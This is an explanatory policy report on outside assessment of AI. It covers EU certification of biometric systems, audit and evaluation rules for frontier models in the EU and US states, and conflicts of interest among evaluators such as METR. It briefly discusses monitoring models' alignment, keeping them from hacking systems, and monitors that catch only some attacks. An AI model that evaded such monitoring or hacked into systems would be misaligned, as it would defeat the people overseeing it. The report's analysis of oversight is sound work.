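If women over 60 make up a fifth of the casino's 2,000 daily visitors, they account for 200,000 comparisons and, at ten false matches per million, about two wrongful alerts a day. The other 1,600 visitors together account for 0.8 alerts a day. An older woman would have a 0.5% chance of a wrongful alert on each visit, compared with 0.05% for everyone else.

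The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the body has to decide whether this difference is acceptable for the intended use. It checks the training data and finds that it also includes very few older women. The Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people the provider intends to use the system on. The body concludes that the data doesn't meet this requirement, refuses the certificate and explains which group was underrepresented.

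The notified body hasn't needed access to the model's parameters, because it could measure the problem from outside and find a likely cause in the data. If it had needed them and the provider had licensed the model from a supplier, access would have depended partly on the contract between the two companies. The Act requires such contracts to specify the technical access that the provider needs to comply, and the omnibus allows fines for breaking this rule.

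The company collects more images, retrains the model and applies again. In a new test with ceiling cameras, the error rate for older women falls to about one per million, and the notified body issues a certificate covering only specified cameras and a particular match threshold (how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert). A year later, a casino complains that the system misses too many people on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false matches. The company wants to make this change but has to ask the notified body first.

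### How closely a notified body has to look

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, deceived its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, usually with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspections. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

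Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have found that the company wasn't buying the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical-device law of the time required a notified body to do.

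In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. Once it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation.

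Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case. A notified body can therefore follow similar procedures across the EU but face different consequences for the same failure, depending on the court and the evidence.

The *Schmitt* judgment interprets an older medical-device directive, so it doesn't settle what the AI Act requires. But Annex VII has a similar structure, with an approved quality system, periodic audits and a power to test, so a court would probably start from the same distinction.

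An AI company could commit much the same fraud as PIP by submitting a carefully tested model for certification and installing a cheaper one for its customers. A notified body that followed *Schmitt* might not have to inspect customers' installations, check the company's invoices for data and computing power, or make unannounced visits unless there were warning signs. It would still have to examine the technical documentation and carry out its audits with due care, and a competent body might do more.

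Suppose several casinos report far more false matches than the certified tests predicted. The body would have good reason to think the system doesn't comply, and another look at the documentation wouldn't be enough. It could test a customer's installation, compare a digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the certified one, or examine the company's records of model updates. *Schmitt* requires the body to do what is necessary to find out whether the system complies, but doesn't prescribe any particular step.

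A notified body may not receive the evidence that would trigger its duty to investigate, because under the AI Act providers report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, not to the body. It can learn about complaints when it audits a provider's monitoring, but a dishonest provider would have reason to hide them.

EU lawmakers responded to PIP by tightening the rules for medical devices. Since 2021, notified bodies have had to audit the manufacturers whose quality systems they certify without notice at least once every five years. Annex VII contains no such rule for biometric AI. An unannounced audit might have found the wrong silicone at PIP, but a software company can replace a model in seconds. Regular checks of the installed version would probably help more than unannounced visits.

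### Dates and designation in late 2026

No provider has to go through this procedure yet. The rules for biometrics and the other listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for biometrics and the other listed uses
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A casino could therefore install a face-recognition system in November 2027 and use it for years without a notified body ever examining it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

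The extra time is partly for setting up the notified bodies. A certifier that wants to become one applies to the notifying authority in its own country, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body as proof of competence. Jacobs and colleagues report that, for Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer a standard for certifying products over one for auditing management systems, since the work involves both. The notifying authority assesses the application and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. Certifiers must also meet legal conditions on independence.

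Notified bodies are designated for particular kinds of system. The omnibus added a list of codes to identify these, with separate codes for the three types of biometric system and for different technologies. A body that examines the casino system would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for machine learning on images and video. Other codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents, though it is unclear how an authority would test a body's competence in a technology that is still emerging.

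Certifiers that already work under a product law can apply for designation under that law and the AI Act in a single application, if the product law provides for one. If they meet certain conditions, they can also assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The omnibus's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. These certifiers may therefore help companies that want an early assessment, but they will probably need the full designation by August 2028.

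No certifier appears to have publicly claimed to have got further than accreditation for assessing biometric systems. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 18 March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for all three types of biometric system, and called itself the first. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described the company as officially authorised to carry out the assessments. But accreditation only proves a company's competence to a notifying authority, which must still designate it, and DEKRA's announcement doesn't mention designation.

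These announcements don't include a reliable total of designated bodies. Readers can check designations in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which lists the tasks each body is designated to perform. A certifier can't issue an Annex VII certificate until it appears there for the AI Act, whatever accreditation it has.

In 2025, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were behind in appointing notifying authorities, which designate notified bodies. The problem seems to have persisted. A Politico report from November 2026, relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), said that 16 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national AI authorities. Six of them, including Austria and Belgium, still hadn't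 chosen any, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. This second-hand account doesn't separate notifying authorities from market surveillance authorities, so it may overstate the obstacle to designation. A provider can also choose a notified body from another country.

### The missing standards

The standards are late too. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to cover ten subjects:

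- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

In the omnibus, lawmakers cited the delay in preparing these standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. According to Mondaq, the postponement is meant to allow time to put the standards in place. AESIA's December 2025 guide lists the conformity assessment framework as still under development and gives no draft number.

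A finished standard gives a provider the legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the Commission publishes the reference with a restriction, the provider of a biometric system still needs a notified body for the restricted part.

Without the standards, notified bodies have to decide for themselves what counts as a representative dataset or an acceptable error rate, so two competent bodies could judge the same face-recognition system differently. They would also receive more applications, because biometric providers can't choose self-assessment without standards or common specifications. If the standards still aren't ready in December 2027, demand for certificates will peak while the bodies have little experience or guidance.

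Once the standards are ready, notified bodies will have clearer criteria, but a biometric provider that applies the standards in full will no longer have to use a notified body. Some providers may still want a certificate because their customers ask for one. The rest would judge for themselves whether they had applied the standards correctly, because the only mandatory outside check in the AI Act's own procedure would become voluntary for them.

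## Laws and codes that call for outside assessment of frontier models

The EU and several US states have adopted rules on testing frontier models or auditing their developers. Most of these rules let the developer choose its own assessor and decide whether a bad result should stop a release. No frontier model needs an outside certificate before release, though some face-recognition systems soon will. Illinois was the first US state to require annual audits of frontier developers, but its rule won't apply until 2028.

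### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks of harm on a large scale. By default, a model falls under these rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements but doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators.

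A signatory to the Code makes tier decisions much as OpenAI does under its own framework. For each systemic risk, the signatory defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The Code leaves the cut-offs to the signatory, which also adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory has to reduce the risk before going ahead.

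The company explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It covers the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office normally receives it by the release date. But if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so customers could use a model for three weeks before any official reads the full report.

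A signatory must also have independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The signatory chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good security. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Code's examples of adequate access, which include the chain of thought, the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Because these are only examples, a company can give less access and argue that it was adequate.

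The Code doesn't require outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would increase the risk. This exemption suits a cheaper or slightly altered version of an existing model. GPT-6 Astra far outscored its predecessor on cyber tests, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exemption on cyber risk.

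A signatory can also go without evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones but found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The signatory must justify the absence of evaluators in its Model Report and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides the model's tier. This exception is easier to misuse. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, and they may all decline if a company offers them too little time or access. The AI Office would have to detect this from the company's own account.

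Under the Code, an evaluator's bad finding doesn't block a release. The company weighs it with its other evidence, and the AI Office may see it in the Model Report. Once the model is on the market, the company must also give free access to more outside evaluators. This lets people the company didn't hire look for problems, but the company still decides who qualifies, using criteria that it publishes.

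### The Commission's own powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists information requests, access to models and recalls among these powers. They also cover companies that didn't sign the Code.

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. If these don't show whether the company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. It can request access through an API or deeper technical means, including the source code. The company has no say in who evaluates the model, and it risks a fine if it refuses access.

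Depending on what it finds, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it would usually discover a mistaken tier decision only after release. That may be too late if the developer has published the model's weights, because people who downloaded them can keep using the model after a recall.

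### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that later passes the revenue limit has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

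The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The right to documents is strong, but the Act doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff. Interviews are a normal part of auditing, so an auditor would have good grounds to ask for them. It's less clear whether an auditor could insist on testing a filter that the documents say blocks 95% of attacks.

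In the report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority.

The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. The Act doesn't clearly entitle them to an unredacted copy, but it protects any they hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

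The Act does not block a release because of a bad audit report. If the report shows that a company broke its own framework, or if the company never has the audit done, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The annual schedule is another weakness. If an auditor reports every March and the company releases a new model in April, the auditor might not review the tier decision for that model for 11 months. By then the company may have replaced it.

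### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance (whether the company has a framework covering the required subjects and follows it) rather than adequacy (whether following the framework would keep the risk low). The Act requires a company to describe its approach to subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

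Suppose a company's framework allows a release if every employee surveyed thinks it "unlikely" that the model could replace a junior researcher, and the survey defines "unlikely" as a chance below 50%. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the company ran the survey and counted the answers correctly. Because a company could follow this rule and still release a dangerous model, an auditor checking adequacy would have to ask what the survey could establish, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

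The EU Code also separates these questions, but it leaves the assessment to the company. At least once a year, a signatory must assess both the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it, and send the assessment to the AI Office.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argues for outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps its promises, and the company's own leaders may not know either. An independent review would give both groups better grounds for confidence, and a company that expects one is more likely to follow its framework. Reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, but Homewood and colleagues think practices from other industries can reduce these problems. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive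 versions, so a company could start with a modest review.

Compliance is also easier to judge than adequacy. In Astra's case, a reviewer could ask for OpenAI's written standard for Critical safeguards and check its date, but judging whether the safeguards were good enough would be much harder. Cotra objects that some risks have no settled measure. This applies mainly to adequacy, which gives companies and governments a reason to start with compliance.

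The objection to compliance reviews is that a company can pass one by meeting a weak standard. A reader who sees that a company "substantially complied" may conclude that its models are safe, when the auditor found only that the company did what it said it would do.

Because Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A company that promises to block 95% of a set of attacks breaks its promise if it blocks 94%, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. A company could also weaken its framework before the audit. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but under the Act, neither the auditor nor the state can reject the change.

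This is a serious objection, but compliance reviews are still worth having. The public can read a framework and criticise its vague promises without special access, but it can't see whether the company keeps them. An auditor could also report that a promise is too vague to test, which would help readers judge its adequacy.

The Illinois audit emphasizes compliance, but it might also cover whether a company's claims about risk are reasonable. The section that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company claims that its model's risk is very low, an auditor could ask whether the evidence made that claim reasonable, much as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's arguments. Auditors may well choose a narrower reading, especially if the companies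 that hire them prefer it.

### California and New York

California and New York regulated frontier developers before Illinois did, but neither requires an audit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently satisfy this last requirement by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators.

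New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Cooley (2026), another law firm, confirms that neither state requires independent audits of developers' compliance programmes. Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement, but neither law as enacted includes one, MultiState reports.

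California returned to AI auditing in 2026, this time with two bills that set rules for the auditors. Both became law on 9 September. The first, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating them.

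No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a voluntary framework. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to hand over its findings on any particular company. A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it over harm from its model, because a court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

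An earlier version of SB 813 would have come closer to checking adequacy. Its definition of an audit included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted definition covers only the controls and processes needed for compliance. An organisation's ability to assess risk still counts towards its designation, but the law does not define a stricter standard for it to apply.

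The other new law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who offers or carries out an audit of the controls that California law requires for an AI system must register first. The auditor's report goes to the company under audit and must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If the company published the report, these disclosures would help readers judge a clean result. Illinois requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but doesn't expressly require them to list what they couldn't get.

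The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking these rules. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so a frontier developer in California can avoid the whole system by not hiring an auditor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

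The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company agrees to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
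- appoint an independent board committee to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal and external assessors

The external assessor judges "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, this is mainly a compliance check. A monitor designed to catch one attack in ten would pass if it did so.

The Accord leaves most practical questions to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The quoted terms don't specify what the assessor may read, and they don't require anyone to publish the findings. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which may settle some of these questions.

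The board committee is the most useful part of the Accord for an assessor. If managers want to ignore a bad finding, the assessor can take it to directors whose job includes making sure the company fixes the problem. The Accord sets no penalty if the directors fail to do so.

Illinois lets a developer comply with its law by following an equivalent federal one, which must require independent audits and set standards for reporting serious incidents that are at least as strict as the state's. The Accord is unlikely to qualify, though its signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law.

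### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had considered several ways to do that but had not passed a comprehensive law. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The federal government would license and supervise verification organisations, and large frontier developers would hire them to perform audits. This would make California's optional arrangement more like the Illinois requirement, with a regulator deciding who could be an auditor. Virginia has also ordered a study of whether such a system would work.

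Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the audits that states already require. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. It's unclear whether the Illinois audit would count as new, since the state had already adopted the rule but companies don't have to follow it until 2028.

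On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep stronger protections, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If Congress adopts this version, Illinois could probably keep its audit even under weaker federal rules.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued for a consistent national standard because differing state laws make compliance complicated and expensive. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

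The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of their AI policy is still unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

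### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Who must have an assessment | Who picks the assessor | What the assessor may see | Who gets the findings | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, apart from two exceptions | The developer | "Adequate" access, for example to the chain of thought and a version with few safeguards | The developer, and the AI Office through the Model Report | The developer weighs it in its tier decision |
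| Commission's powers under the AI Act | Any provider of a general-purpose model that the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | Documents and the model, including source code if needed | The Commission | Required safeguards, restriction, recall or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The attorney general may sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
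| California SB 53 | Nobody | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer, which discloses how far evaluators were involved | No set consequence |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | The developer, from organisations the state designates | Whatever the developer agrees to | No required recipient | No set consequence, though the audit may be relevant in court |
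| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody; the law regulates auditors | The company, from registered auditors | Whatever the company agrees to, with material gaps listed in the report | The company | The auditor recommends fixes where appropriate |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer agrees to | No audit report required | No set consequence |
| White House Accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem, with no penalty if it doesn't |

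## Who chooses, pays and supervises the assessor

Most rules on frontier models let the developer choose its own assessor, and the developer often pays the assessor too. This gives the assessor reasons to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. It may want the next contract, it needs access to the next model, and its staff may have friends at the company or hope to work there. Evaluators and lawmakers have devised safeguards against these pressures, but some only disclose the pressures to readers.

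### Choosing the assessor

A developer can get a misleadingly good report from honest assessors. Suppose three competent assessors each have an independent 80% chance of catching a particular flaw in a safeguard. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, that report will omit the flaw if any one of them misses it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single assessor. A developer can get a similar result more slowly by dropping assessors that find problems and rehiring those that don't.

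Naming an assessor before it has any results makes it harder for the developer to drop it quietly, because the public would notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with their embedded evaluators. But the developer still decides which assessor examines which question, and Mother Jones criticises OpenAI's ability to set different terms for each of its four evaluators. An assessor with a narrow assignment may report accurately on a part of the company where little was wrong.

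Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. US financial law partly addresses the same problem by having a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts will be examined, hire a listed company's auditor. The board committees in the White House Accord could hire AI assessors in the same way, though under the Accord's published terms they only receive the assessor's reports.

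### Paying the assessor

Apollo Research charges developers for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market rate, as in more established industries. The company doesn't accept pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation.

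These rules remove the most obvious incentive, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. Apollo's published rules don't cap the share of its income that can come from one developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) whether auditors in general would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

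Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The problem with this arrangement is that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

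Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A damning evaluation could hurt those sales, which might matter more to Accenture than its evaluation fee. Having Faculty lead the work reduces this potential conflict of interest only a little, since Accenture owns Faculty. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

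More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions for embedded evaluators: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those developers, and no payment should depend on their findings. Apollo's fees appear compatible with these conditions, but Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic does not, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests.

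It's unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests between developers and their auditors would cover a joint business group.

Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes such a pool, an AI Assessment Fund that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The plan argues against relying on donations because they are unpredictable and too small to support a large field.

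A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on whether one developer is satisfied. But the Forum represents the companies under assessment, so the fund would need rules to stop Forum members from controlling where the money goes. If developers kept choosing their own evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

### Access and free computing credits

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

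The main safeguard in use is disclosure. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. For example, according to SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 according to the standard. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days.

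A reader of that disclosure knows to give the results less weight. But publishing it didn't get SecureBio more time, and an evaluator that refuses a short window may get no access at all. The developer could then hire a less demanding evaluator. Disclosure also can't show whether an evaluator softened a finding so that it would be invited back.

Outside auditors may still have to bargain for access after a company publicly promises it. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, says auditors were still negotiating for small improvements after Altman had promised them employee-like access. OpenAI fired Balesni and two colleagues that week, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, Balesni and one of the others believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right,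 the remaining staff may now be more careful about talking to an assessor.

Free computing credits create a milder version of the same dependence. Testing AI agents on long tasks uses a lot of computing power, and developers often let evaluators run their models for free. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that these credits and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

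METR could use donations to pay for access to public models, which would remove part of this incentive. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer offers it. The EU Code already obliges its signatories to give outside evaluators free access after a release. A similar duty before release would make the credits less of a favour, as long as someone other than the developer decided who qualified.

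### Shared staff and social circles

The people who know enough to assess a frontier developer have often worked for one. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

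An assessor's future job prospects may matter as much as past jobs. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes a stream of outside experts joining AI companies and compares it to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in economics, philosophy or political science. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to soften criticism now, and that incentive would not appear in any record of payments.

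Recusal deals with some conflicts of interest. Apollo recuses people with a financial interest, and a company can check fairly easily whether someone owns shares. Friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to define. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs a person's skills against their potential bias, so someone with a close tie may still work on an assessment if METR needs their skills.

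Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. The field is so small that a long general ban would exclude many of the people who know where problems are likely to be. A rule against assessing a former employer for a year or two would exclude fewer of them, though it wouldn't do much to prevent bias from friendships.

### The dispute over METR

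The debate about assessors' independence has centred on METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has a team inside the company. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and evaluations, but uses model access and free credits from developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. METR lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute among its supporters, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

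Critics say this still leaves METR too close to Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes the case in openly partisan terms, drawing on New York Post reporting. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who used to share a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The article also objects to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving, a funder associated with that movement.

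Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an allegation by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly help to fund METR, through Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife) and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Forbes later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

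Protos did not check whether the allegation was true. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares didn't go to his organisation. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. Protos also doubles the $71 million to get an annual figure of $142 million. This may overstate METR's budget, because donors can spread a commitment over several years.

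METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It now also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in the undated *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR also says it has autonomy over its research methods, and it has disclosed some ties to AI companies. Its office is in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. In one assessment, some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

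The critics have identified plausible sources of bias, but their evidence varies in quality. Barnes's interest in effective altruism at university is weak evidence of how METR would grade a staff survey. El Destape notes that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the personal ties are not limited to Anthropic. A large donor with a financial interest in Anthropic would create a more serious conflict of interest. METR could help settle whether it has such a donor by publishing a full list of its large donors and their known holdings in AI companies.

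METR's published work is some evidence against capture. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have criticised its staff survey or suggested that its models might have crossed an early warning threshold. But METR also agreed each time that the risk was low, and critics can reasonably ask whether a team without its connections would have agreed. The best way to find out would be to give the same access to a second team with different funders and few personal ties to Anthropic.

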